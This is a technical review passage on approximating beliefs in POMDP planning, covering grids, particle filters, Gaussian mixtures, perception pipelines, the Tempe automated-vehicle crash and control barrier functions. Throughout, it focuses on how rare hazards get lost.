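In Hauskrecht's version, the planner starts from each belief that puts all probability on one state, simulates the actions that currently look best, and adds the first belief it reaches that is not yet in the grid. On a maze with 20 states, 80 points chosen this way gave a tighter upper bound than a regular grid of 210 points. Points chosen at random hardly improved the bound. Random beliefs tend to spread probability over many states, whereas an agent that starts out certain of its state has only a few possible states one step later.

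Tighter value estimates did not lead to better behaviour, however. The grid controllers in this maze scored below QMDP, a much simpler method that plans as though all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. Hauskrecht's explanation is that the choice of action depends more on the value function's shape than on its level. Nearest neighbour gives a staircase-shaped function and his fast form of interpolation gives a sawtooth, and neither matches the true shape.

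Finding the neighbours of a belief also takes longer with irregular points than on a regular grid. Hauskrecht suggested refining a regular grid only in some regions, but left this for future work. Zhou and Hansen built such a variable-resolution regular grid in 2001. All these planners judge their points by estimated reward, so they add no extra detail for a harm that the designer has left out of the reward.

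### Maps that are fine nearby and coarse far away

When a belief is about places, distance is a natural way to decide where it should be precise. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-uniform State Representations for Adaptive Search* (Manjanna, van Hoof and Dudek, 2019) applied this rule to a simulated aircraft looking for a lost person. The search area was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each 100 metres square, and a map gave the probability that the person was in each cell. The aircraft moved one cell at a time and scanned the cell it entered. If the person was not there, the probability for that cell dropped to zero.

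The researchers compared two inputs for the learned policy. One listed the probability of every cell, arranged around the aircraft. The other had only 24 numbers, with separate values for cells near the aircraft and averages for more distant cells, taken over blocks that grew with distance. The reward was the amount of probability that the aircraft cleared, with earlier clearing worth more. They proved that this reward has the same expected value as a reward for the discovery itself, with less random variation.

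The 24-number policy collected more reward than the uniform one, even after extensive training and even though the blocks contain nothing that the full list lacks. Manjanna and colleagues suggest that averaging acts as a regulariser, keeping the policy from fitting accidental details of the training maps. The policy also had only one weight for each combination of input number and direction of movement, so a more flexible learner might make better use of the full list. The experiment supports using coarse distant cells to aid learning, but it does not show that distant detail is worthless.

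The task contained no hazards, and averaging affects hazards differently from search targets. Suppose a distant block of 100 cells has an average hazard probability of 0.005. Every cell may have a probability of 0.005, or one cell may have 0.5 and the rest zero. In the first case, if the hazards are independent, any path through ten cells has about a 5% chance of meeting one. In the second, the risk is 50% on a path through the bad cell and zero on a path around it. A policy that receives only the average has to treat the two cases alike.

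For the search aircraft this would usually be a temporary problem, because it kept the full map and recalculated the 24 numbers at every step, so a dangerous cell would stand out again as the aircraft came closer. An agent that deletes the fine map to save memory cannot recover the detail later. The blur also does lasting harm if an agent has to commit to an action while the hazard is still far away. Examples are a lorry that needs 150 metres to stop but has a fine map of only the first 100, and a drone with enough battery for only one route. The fine region should therefore extend at least as far ahead as the agent has to commit. The designer could also store the highest hazard probability in each block next to the average, which would distinguish the two blocks above.

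### Refining only when two actions are too close

An agent that still has the exact belief can start with a coarse version and consult more detail only if the choice of action depends on it. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing first establishes only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.25. Driving is then worth between −242.5 and −192, so waiting is better and the vehicle needs no more detail. If $p$ lies between 0 and 0.05, driving is worth between −40.5 and 10, and the vehicle has to look more closely. Narrowing the range to 0–0.025 still doesn't decide the action. Narrowing it to 0.0125–0.025 does, because driving is then worth between −15.25 and about −2.6, so waiting is better. Because this vehicle works with ranges, it cannot mistake a coarse figure for an exact one, as the vehicle that rounded 0.02 to 0 did.

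*No Compromise in Solution Quality* (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023) developed this idea for robots whose reward depends on the belief itself, such as robots rewarded for reducing uncertainty about their location. The planner represents a belief with sampled states and measures uncertainty by entropy. Estimating the entropy means comparing every sample before a move with every sample after it, so 300 samples require 90,000 comparisons at each of the many future beliefs the planner considers. With a subset of 30 samples, the planner can calculate both a lower and an upper bound on that estimate using about 17,000 comparisons in total.

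The planner works as follows.

1. Calculate cheap lower and upper bounds on the reward at each future belief, and combine them into bounds on the value of each action.
2. Take the action with the highest lower bound.
3. If this lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound of every other action, choose that action and stop.
4. Otherwise, add samples at some of the future beliefs, which tightens the bounds, and return to step 2.

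The simplified planner chooses the same action as the unsimplified one if its reward bounds meet three conditions. The bounds must enclose the true reward at every future belief, never loosen as the planner adds samples, and meet at the exact value once it uses all of them. Zhitnikov and colleagues prove that their entropy bounds satisfy all three. The process always ends, because in the worst case the planner uses all the samples at every future belief.

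In reported simulations, planning is significantly faster and the choices are identical. The gain depends on how much the actions differ in value. If two actions are almost equally good, the planner has to refine nearly everything, and the extra bookkeeping can make it slower than the original planner. The gain also tends to be smaller in Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to actions it had set aside, so the planner can't dismiss an action permanently.

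The method suits some safety rules particularly well. In one test problem, the robot receives a large bonus if its next belief assigns a high enough probability to being safe, and an equally large penalty if not. The penalty lowers the value of unsafe actions so much that the planner can reject them using only the coarsest bounds and use its computation to compare the safe ones.

The guarantee only compares the simplified planner with the original one. If none of the 300 samples has a person on the crossing, both planners will miss the person. The method saves computing time but not memory, because the robot has to keep all 300 samples in case it needs them.

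### Coarse readings and short windows

A designer can also coarsen the information from which the agent forms its belief. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, explain why this may be easier than putting a grid on the beliefs. Earlier research proved that policies on quantised beliefs (those rounded to a finite set) approach the optimum as the set becomes finer. But when the hidden state is continuous, it is difficult to find a finite set with a member close to every possible distribution.

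One alternative is to divide the range of hidden states into bins and keep a probability for each bin. The loss is at most proportional to the bin width if costs, movements and sensor probabilities all change gradually with the state. At a cliff edge, the cost changes abruptly. A bin that straddles the edge includes both safe ground and a fatal fall, so the bound does not apply, however narrow the bin is.

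Dividing the sensor readings into bins does not require gradual costs. It requires only that costs are bounded and that the probability of a reading changes gradually from one reading to the next. The agent can then remember just its last $N$ binned readings and actions, and act as though its belief before that window had always been the same fixed distribution. Let $C$ be the largest cost, $w$ the width of the bins and $\kappa$ the fastest rate at which the likelihood changes from one reading to another. The expected extra cost is at most

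$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\gamma\kappa w+4\alpha^N\big),\qquad \alpha=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O),$$

as long as $\alpha$ is below 1. Here $\delta_T$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from two different states under the same action, and $\delta_O$ is the smallest overlap between the readings that two states produce. The first term comes from the bins. The second is a form of filter stability, and limits how much the forgotten past can still matter.

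The crossing fails this test. With people coming and going as before, $\delta_T$ is 0.2 and $\delta_O$ is 0.35, so $\alpha$ is 1.32. Oddly, the crossing could pass with a worse detector, because the condition holds once $\delta_O$ exceeds 0.75. Kara and colleagues note that the underlying theorem favours uninformative sensors, whose readings cannot push two beliefs far apart. If people moved fast enough to raise $\delta_T$ to 0.5, $\alpha$ would fall to 0.825. Even then, with costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing an extra cost below 0.2 would take a window of 47 steps. With two possible readings and two actions at each step, there would be about $10^{28}$ different windows.

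A second condition, which does cover the crossing, requires that every reading is possible in every state and that every state can lead to every other. But the formula guarantees so little forgetting per step that the bound takes more than 560 steps to halve, while five "nothing" readings in a row actually bring $p$ below 0.0099, whatever it was before them.

Coarser bins can help a sensor meet this second condition, because merging a reading that is impossible in some state with one that is possible there gives a combined reading that is possible in that state. This makes the mathematics easier but can discard useful information. The delivery robot's view through the glass door was useful because it could never report "empty" with somebody inside. If the designer merges that reading with a vaguer one, a shield can no longer use it to rule out "occupied".

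With limited memory, a designer has to choose between finer bins and a longer window. Kara and colleagues compare a sensor that reveals almost everything, where finer bins help and older readings add little, with one that reveals almost nothing, where only a longer window reduces the bound. Adding a bin also takes much less memory than adding a step to the window. With ten bins, four actions and a window of four steps, an eleventh bin makes the number of possible windows about 1.5 times as large, while a fifth step makes it 40 times as large.

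A short window is most dangerous where the world changes slowly. In the original crossing, where nobody steps on or off during the approach, the vehicle might keep only its last five readings and start from a fixed belief of 0.02 before them. After two "person" readings and then four "nothing" readings, the first "person" reading has dropped out of the window, so the vehicle calculates $p=0.003$ and drives. With both "person" readings included, the probability is 0.038 and driving has an expected reward of about −29.

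Windows suit learning because the agent can read them off directly, without a model of the world. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation from experience. When the "situation" is a window, the usual justification for the method fails, since histories that share a window may have different futures. Kara and colleagues prove that Q-learning on windows of binned readings still converges to the solution of the finite model described above. That solution is near-optimal when the bins are narrow enough and the window is long enough for the earlier past to stop mattering. The result concerns expected cost. At the crossing, most histories that end in one "person" report and four "nothing" readings contain no earlier alarm, so the value that the vehicle learns for driving would mainly reflect those histories, and the vehicle would apply the same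 value after two alarms.

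## Particle sets and single Gaussians

Unlike a fixed grid, which uses the same points whatever the agent has seen, a particle set moves with the belief. The agent keeps $N$ sampled states, called particles, each of which stands for a share of the probability. The set can follow a belief of any shape in a world of any size, but it assigns zero probability to any state without a particle. A single Gaussian gives every state some probability, but it can describe only one cluster.

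### Propagate, weight, resample

After each action $a$ and observation $o$, a particle filter updates the set in three steps.

1. Propagate: for each particle $s$, draw a next state $s'$ from the transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$.
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of the observation in its new state.
3. Resample: draw $N$ new particles from the old ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and give them all equal weight.

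The third step, resampling, deals with uneven weights. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* that a few particles typically end up with much larger weights than the rest. Resampling copies the heavy particles and removes most of the light ones.

Suppose the vehicle at the blind crossing has 100 particles, two of which are in the state "person". A "nothing" reading gives those two a weight of 0.3 each and the other 98 a weight of 0.95 each. The weighted share of "person" is then 0.0064, which is exactly right. But if the vehicle resamples, there is a 53% chance that none of the 100 new particles is in the state "person". In that case, $p$ stays at zero whatever the later readings are, as it did after rounding. If the vehicle keeps the uneven weights instead, a "person" reading raises $p$ to the correct 0.083.

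Propagation can restore a lost hypothesis if the state can change. For example, if people walk onto an empty crossing with probability 0.01 per step, propagation has a 63% chance of putting at least one of 100 particles back on "person" at the next step.

An unweighted filter discards even more. It simulates an observation for each particle and keeps only those whose observation matches the real one. With a continuous sensor, an exact match has probability zero. Lim and colleagues say this is why POMCP and DESPOT, two popular online planners, fail to find optimal policies when observations are continuous.

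### How often a sample misses a hazard

If a hazard has probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples contain no instance of it is $(1-p)^N$.

| Hazard probability | 100 particles | 500 particles | 10,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

An agent would need about 69,000 particles to reduce the chance of missing the rarer hazard to one in a thousand. The table covers only one draw of a particle set. A vehicle that draws a fresh set of 100 particles for each of 20 decisions, with $p=0.02$ throughout, has a 94% chance of missing the person at least once.

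A particle set that includes the hazard can still lead to the wrong decision. At $p=0.02$ the vehicle should wait, but it does so only if more than 0.99% of its particles represent a person. With 100 particles, one is enough. With 500 it takes five, and there is a 2.8% chance of drawing fewer, so the vehicle makes the wrong choice about 700 times as often as it draws no particles representing a person.

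By the same formula, if none of 500 independent samples contains a hazard, the agent can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 0.006. Resampled particles support an even weaker conclusion because many of them are copies.

### Sampling more where mistakes are costly

An ordinary filter places its particles by probability alone. Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, object that this is wrong for something like a Space Shuttle, where an engine failure is extremely unlikely but a filter that doesn't track it may lose the mission. Their filter draws each state in proportion to $r(s)\,b(s)$, where $r(s)$ measures the cost of losing track of that state. The only changes are to draw the first particles from this distribution and to replace the weight in step 2 with

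$$w=\frac{r(s')}{r(s)}\,O(s',a,o).$$

Dividing by $r(s)$ removes the extra share that the old particle received for its own risk, so the factor does not build up over time. (The name has nothing to do with the exponential utility described earlier, which control theorists also call risk-sensitive.)

Thrun and colleagues calculate $r$ by solving a fully observable planning problem with an added flag for whether the filter is tracking well. The controller takes the best action when it is, and a mixture of random and worst-possible actions when it isn't. $r(s)$ is the difference in expected cost between the two cases. For a single decision at the crossing, the worst action costs 1,000 more than the best if a person is there and 10 more if the crossing is clear, so $r$ is 100 times larger for "person". At $p=0.02$, about 67% of the particles would then represent "person". For a hazard with a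 probability of one in ten thousand, the chance that none of 500 particles represents it falls from 95% to 0.7%. To recover the actual probability from such a set, an agent has to divide each particle's weight by $r(s)$.

The main experiment used the robot Pearl at dinner time in a care home, where it was not allowed to cross certain boundaries because it might hurt somebody. The researchers "kidnapped" the robot by moving it to an unknown place, and it had to work out its position again. In three high-risk places, the standard filter needed 120, 301 and 63 sensor readings to recover, and the risk-sensitive filter needed 89, 203 and 53. A simple planner that assumed the robot was at its most likely position broke the boundary rule 96 times with the standard filter and 57 times with the risk-sensitive one, which is still a lot in a dining room full of elderly people. The paper calls this almost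 twice as safe, but the reduction is 40%. Both filters needed practically the same amount of computation.

In a second test, a simulated rover had a wheel stuck against a rock and later a broken gear. With 1,000 particles, the risk-sensitive filter identified the faults with almost no error, while the standard filter still made errors with 100,000. Thrun and colleagues caution that these results came from simulated data and a loss function they had tuned by hand.

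The risk factor helps dangerous particles survive, but propagation still follows the natural probabilities, so few particles may become dangerous in the first place. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 steps, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 particles enters the fault state at the step when the fault happens.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, change the draw itself. Their starting point is DESPOT, which searches ahead over a limited number of sampled scenarios. Each scenario fixes a starting state and the random numbers that decide everything afterwards. A vehicle driving among pedestrians may have no scenario with a collision in it, and then it plans as if collisions could not happen. The new planner, IS-DESPOT, draws scenarios from a different distribution $q$ that favours important events, and multiplies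 each result by the weight $p/q$, the scenario's natural probability divided by its probability under $q$. The weights keep the average correct. The estimate has the least variance when

$$q^*(s)\propto |f(s)|\,p(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the quantity to be averaged, here the reward.

For driving at the crossing, $q^*$ again draws "person" 67% of the time. Each "person" sample gets a weight of 0.030 and each "clear" sample a weight of 2.98, so their weighted values are −29.8 and +29.8. The standard deviation per sample falls from 141 to 28, which makes 100 weighted samples about as accurate as 2,500 ordinary ones. With 100 samples, the chance of wrongly choosing to drive falls from 13% to less than 0.05%.

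In real planning problems, the best $q$ depends on the values that the planner is trying to find, and the weight of a long scenario is a product of one ratio per step, so it can vary enormously. Building $q$ by hand takes detailed knowledge of the task, so Luo and colleagues also offer a way to learn it in advance, which they describe as a first step. They prove that IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's theoretical guarantee for any reasonable $q$ and report significantly better performance on tasks with rare but critical events. Like adaptive grids, this method and the risk-sensitive filter do not account for any harm that the designer has left out of the reward or cost.

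### How many samples a decision needs

Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs*, leave the sampling distribution alone and ask how many samples it takes to choose the right plan. They assume that a planner has already worked out a set of candidate plans and the value of each plan in every state. Averaging a plan's value over the particles then estimates its value under the belief. To keep the error in one direction below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

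$$N=\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $R$ is the gap between the plan's best and worst values over all states. With several plans, one divides $\delta$ by their number.

A possible catastrophe, however improbable, increases $R$ and therefore the number of samples the formula gives. For driving at the crossing, $R$ is 1,010, and at $p=0.02$ the estimate must be within 10.2 of the true value to rule out driving. The formula gives about 14,700 samples for 95% confidence, although 500 samples lead to the right choice 97% of the time.

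Because the formula is so conservative, the adaptive version draws samples in batches. After each batch it calculates a range for every plan's value and stops once the lower end for the best plan is above the upper end for all the others, or close enough. If a first batch of 100 contained no person, driving would appear to be worth 10, but with a margin of about 124 either way, so the vehicle would have to keep sampling. The fixed $R$ provides this protection. Poupart and colleagues suggest using some samples to estimate the variance and tighten the ranges, which could weaken the protection here because 100 "clear" particles have zero variance.

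Ordinary sampling was tested from 5,000 random starting beliefs on three problems with 32 to 128 states. Over 15 steps, using 20 samples per step reduced reward by an average of 0.10 to 0.12, and using 160 reduced it by about 0.02. Always choosing the worst action would have reduced it by 5.8 to 34. But on one of the problems, acting on a belief picked at random reduced reward by only 0.11, so good results there are weak evidence that the sampling works well. Drawing in batches cut the number of samples from 139 to about 80 on one problem and from 106 to about 60 on another, but saved none on the third. Because random beliefs are usually spread out, these tests also provide little evidence about how sampling handles a hazard with a probability of one in ten thousand.

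### What the guarantee for particle beliefs covers

Lim and colleagues prove a general result about planning with particles. They treat the whole weighted set as the state of a new, fully observable problem and compare the best achievable values in the two problems. For any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some finite number of particles $C$ ensures that

$$\big|Q^*(b,a)-Q^*_C(\bar b,a)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

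with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $Q^*(b,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ at belief $b$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $Q^*_C(\bar b,a)$ is the same for the particle set $\bar b$. The result requires that:

- rewards are bounded, the number of actions is finite and the task ends within a fixed number of steps $D$;
- the agent can simulate the world and calculate the probability of each observation;
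- no sequence of observations is more than $d_{\max}$ times as probable given the true states as it is on average.

The required $C$ does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, so the approach can work in continuous worlds, but it depends heavily on the horizon and the accuracy. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95, 20 steps, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the paper's formula gives nearly 500 billion particles for an error below 0.2, even if $d_{\max}$ is small. Like the earlier bounds, the theorem explains why the method converges but cannot be used to certify a working system.

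A modest number of particles often works well in practice. With one second of planning per step, a simple planner built on the theorem scored 58.9 on a navigation problem, compared with −14.9 for POMCP. On a submarine hunt, it scored 86.0, compared with 30.0 for POMCP.

Rare harm affects the guarantee in two ways. A hazard that the sensors can eventually reveal makes $d_{\max}$ large. With $p=0.0001$ at the crossing, three "person" reports in a row are about 2,150 times as probable if somebody is there as they are on average, and part of the formula for $C$ grows with the square of this ratio. Severe harm also raises the largest possible loss, which increases $C$ in the same way. But the guarantee again concerns only expected reward, which a hazard with probability 0.0001 and a loss of 1,000 changes by just 0.1. A planner that ignores the hazard can therefore still be accurate to within 0.2.

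Another gap between the theorem and a running robot is the assumption that the agent updates its belief exactly between decisions, which Lim and colleagues use to show that the resulting policy is near-optimal. Their experiments used a second particle filter for this update, with extra particles to make sure that *likely* states were present. If this filter loses a hazard, the planner cannot take it into account.

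### Tail risk from a few particles

Zhitnikov and Indelman favour applying tail measures such as conditional value at risk to the distance between the robot and the nearest safe place, because this limits how deep into an obstacle the robot could end up. A planner can estimate such measures directly from a particle set by sorting the particles by this distance and averaging the largest values, but an average over the worst 1% of 500 particles uses only five of them.

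Suppose the vehicle drives when $p=0.0001$. The true average loss in the worst 1% of cases is 0.1, since one in a hundred of those cases loses 1,000 and the rest gain 10. In 95% of samples, all 500 particles are in the "clear" state, and the estimate is a *gain* of 10. In nearly all the others, one of the five worst particles is in the "person" state, and the estimate is a loss of 192. The average of these estimates is roughly right, but each one is far from the true value. Drawing more samples from the dangerous states and giving each less weight, as IS-DESPOT does, would help here too.

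### One Gaussian for two lanes

A Kalman filter keeps only a mean $m$ and a covariance. In one dimension, with an object that stands still, a reading $o$ with noise variance $v$ changes the mean and the variance $P$ to

$$m'=m+K(o-m),\qquad P'=(1-K)P,\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+v}.$$

A single Gaussian, stored as a mean and a covariance, represents the belief exactly if the world is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. The belief about an object's position and velocity on a plane then takes 14 numbers. Extended and unscented Kalman filters use the same summary as an approximation when the world is not linear.

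Suppose that an obstacle is equally likely to be in the left or the right lane. The lane centres are 1.75 metres either side of the marking between the lanes, and the obstacle's position within its lane has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The mean position is on the marking. The Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a 22% chance that the obstacle is within half a metre of the marking, but the true chance is less than one in a billion. It also gives a 14% chance that the obstacle is within half a metre of the left lane's centre, where the true chance is 49%. A planner that used only the mean would steer around the marking and hit the obstacle about half the time.

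The error is harder to notice when one lane is much more likely. If the obstacle is in the right lane with probability 0.98 and the left with probability 0.02, the Gaussian is centred almost in the right lane, which looks sensible. But it puts the chance that the obstacle is near the centre of the left lane at less than one in ten million. The true chance is 2%, so a vehicle using the Gaussian and the payoffs from the crossing would drive down the left lane when it should wait.

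A new sensor reading doesn't fix this. If a sensor with a standard deviation of half a metre places the obstacle at the centre of the left lane, Bayes' rule makes the left lane almost certain. But the Kalman update moves the mean to 13 centimetres left of the marking and reduces the standard deviation to 36 centimetres, so the estimate narrows around a place where the obstacle cannot be. A neural network that outputs only a mean and a covariance has the same problem.

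### Mixtures and pruned hypotheses

A Gaussian mixture keeps a Gaussian and a probability for each hypothesis, here one per lane. Each Gaussian gets its own Kalman update, and Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the reading under that hypothesis. If the left lane starts with a probability of 2%, the single reading above makes it the most probable lane.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly. If every step has two possible explanations, such as whether the obstacle changed lanes or which of two objects caused a reading, 20 steps produce more than a million combinations. The filter therefore has to merge hypotheses or delete the improbable ones. Merging the hypotheses for the two lanes brings back the single Gaussian. Deleting every hypothesis with a probability below 5% removes the one for the left lane. The remaining Gaussian has such a small variance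 that it would take seven readings from the centre of the left lane to move its mean across the marking.

Deleting hypotheses with a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and rescaling the rest initially changes the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$. A planner with a collision probability limit of 0.01 that has pruned hypotheses with a total probability of 0.001 can therefore stay within the limit by keeping the calculated risk below 0.009.

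This holds only until the next reading. At the crossing, a deleted "person" hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 should rise to 0.014 after one "person" report and 0.16 after two. To keep the bound valid, the agent can store the deleted total as a single number and update it pessimistically,

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon L_{\max}}{\varepsilon L_{\max}+(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{kept}}},$$

where $L_{\text{kept}}$ is the probability of the reading under the remaining mixture and $L_{\max}$ is its highest probability in any state. This number can rise but never fall, since the agent no longer knows which hypotheses it deleted and cannot count a reassuring reading against them. Like the vehicle that always rounded towards the hazard, the agent may end up refusing to move.

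The filter would do better to prune hypotheses by probability multiplied by cost. The left-lane hypothesis has a probability of only 0.02, but a collision there has a cost of 1,000, so by that measure it should be among the last the filter deletes.

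## From noisy perception to a safe control action

The filters in the previous section use readings with known error probabilities. In a robot or vehicle, a reading usually passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the filter, and each may replace a range of possibilities with a single answer.

### One signal from sensor to brakes

In a vehicle built from separate modules, a signal typically takes this route:

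1. A sensor, such as a camera, records an image.
2. A detector draws a box around each object and scores the possible labels. It usually passes on only the highest-scoring label, and only if the score is above a threshold.
3. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames and estimates the object's position and velocity, often with a Kalman filter.
4. A planner predicts where the object will go and chooses a path around it.
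5. A controller turns the path into steering and braking, using a single estimate of the state.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) writes this chain as

$$o=p(x),\qquad \hat x=q(o,e),\qquad u=\pi(\hat x),$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $o$ the observation, $e$ the perception error, $\hat x$ the estimate and $u$ the control command. The controller $\pi$ receives only $\hat x$. If two situations produce the same estimate, they get the same command, even if one estimate is nearly certain and the other is a guess.

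The threshold in step 2 can already remove information needed to choose a safe action. The detector at the blind crossing reports "nothing" with probability 0.3 if a person is there and 0.95 if nobody is. Suppose it reports "nothing" both for a blank image and for a faint shape that scores just below the threshold. A faint shape has probability 0.25 if a person is there and 0.05 if nobody is, while a blank image has probability 0.05 and 0.90 respectively. Starting from $p=0.02$, a faint shape should raise the probability of a person to 0.093, and the vehicle should wait. A blank image should lower it to 0.001, and the vehicle should drive. If the vehicle receives only "nothing", it calculates 0.0064 in both cases and drives.

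### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Perception errors differ in how they affect the steps that follow.

- Random noise changes from frame to frame. If each reading of an object's position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average of 25 readings has one of 0.1 metres.
- A systematic error stays the same. If a badly aligned camera places everything half a metre too far left, 25 readings leave the estimate half a metre out, and the filter still reports an uncertainty of 0.1 metres.
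- Delay makes a correct reading out of date. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels six metres while its software takes 0.3 seconds to process an image.
- Overconfidence is an error in the stated uncertainty. A detector may be right 90% of the time when its score is 0.99, or a filter may report too small a variance.

These errors can combine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses the location of an obstacle hidden from view. The robot predicts a clear path and takes it, and the delay in carrying out its commands leaves too little time to stop.

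Repeated errors are especially harmful when a filter assumes that frames are independent. Suppose the detector always misses the 30% of people who wear dark clothing, and its false alarms also last for the whole approach. Every frame then gives the same reading as the first. Starting from $p=0.05$, one "nothing" reading correctly lowers $p$ to 0.016, and the vehicle should wait. Further "nothing" readings add no information, but the filter multiplies the odds by 0.316 each time, as if each frame were new evidence. After the second reading, the filter calculates 0.005 and the vehicle drives, at a true expected reward of −6.5. After the fifth, the filter calculates 0.00017, which is about a hundred times too low.

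One fix is to add the lasting cause to the hidden state, so the filter tracks "clear", "visible person" and "person the detector misses". The belief is then sufficient again, provided the designer knows that such people exist and roughly how common they are.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

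The vehicle's lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras worked, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The problem was how the software turned detections into a predicted path. It gave each object a label, and most labels came with a goal. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions), but stopped using that history whenever the label changed.

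| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Unavailable | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Unavailable | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | In use again | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at each change | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
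| 2.6 | Bicycle | Unavailable | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | In use again | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Unavailable | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Unavailable | In the Volvo's lane, on a collision course |

A person walking at a normal pace moves nearly six metres sideways between the first detection and the reading at 1.5 seconds. That movement was the best evidence of where she was going, but the software discarded it each time it changed her label. Even when the software had some history, the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" was to travel along the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, even though it had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

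By the time the prediction was right, the vehicle was moving at 43 mph with roughly 22 metres to go. Stopping at the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres. The software then waited one second, as designed, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision. It sounded its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow gradually. The recorded speed just before impact was 39 mph.

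The NTSB did not name the tracking software as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a video throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against inattention, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture;
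- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

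After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But that version included several changes, including to the classification, so the result does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

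### Barrier functions with an uncertain state

The controller can also allow for errors that the earlier modules have made. A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe. A safety filter lets $h$ fall only slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant (or, more generally, an increasing function). At every moment the filter picks the command closest to the planner's among those that satisfy this condition. Like a shield, it leaves safe commands unchanged, but it works with continuous motion.

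Suppose a vehicle must stay at least five metres from a person at distance $d$. With $h=d-5$ and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the vehicle's speed can be at most $0.5(d-5)$ metres per second. If it estimates that the person is 25 metres away, the limit is 10 metres per second. If the person is actually 21 metres away, the limit should be 8, so the four-metre error allows the vehicle to go up to 2 metres per second too fast.

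For the many machines in which the command $u$ enters linearly, the condition can be written as $\phi(x)+\psi(x)u\ge0$. The first term does not depend on the command, and the second is the command's effect. The methods below differ in how they account for possible differences between the true state $x$ and the estimate $\hat x$.

| Method | Condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\phi(\hat x)+\psi(\hat x)u\ge0$ | Ignores the error |
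| Measurement-robust | $\phi(\hat x)+\psi(\hat x)u\ge\varepsilon(L_\phi+L_\psi\lVert u\rVert)$ | May have no solution if the error is large |
| Tuned margin | $\phi(\hat x)+\psi(\hat x)u\ge\gamma_1\lVert\psi(\hat x)\rVert+\gamma_2^2\lVert\psi(\hat x)\rVert^2$ | May protect only a looser safety limit |
| Set-based | $\phi(s)+\psi(s)u\ge0$ for every possible state $s$ | May find no command that suits them all |
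| Drift-robust | $\min_s\phi(s)+\psi(\hat x)u\ge0$ | May misjudge the command's effect |

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) introduced the second method in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in the estimate, and $L_\phi$ and $L_\psi$ are the fastest rates at which $\phi$ and $\psi$ change with the state. In the example, $\varepsilon=4$ lowers the speed limit to exactly 8 metres per second. The theorem guarantees safety if the error bound always holds and the condition always has a solution. It also assumes that a single measurement determines the state, so it does not cover the case of a person hidden behind a parked van.

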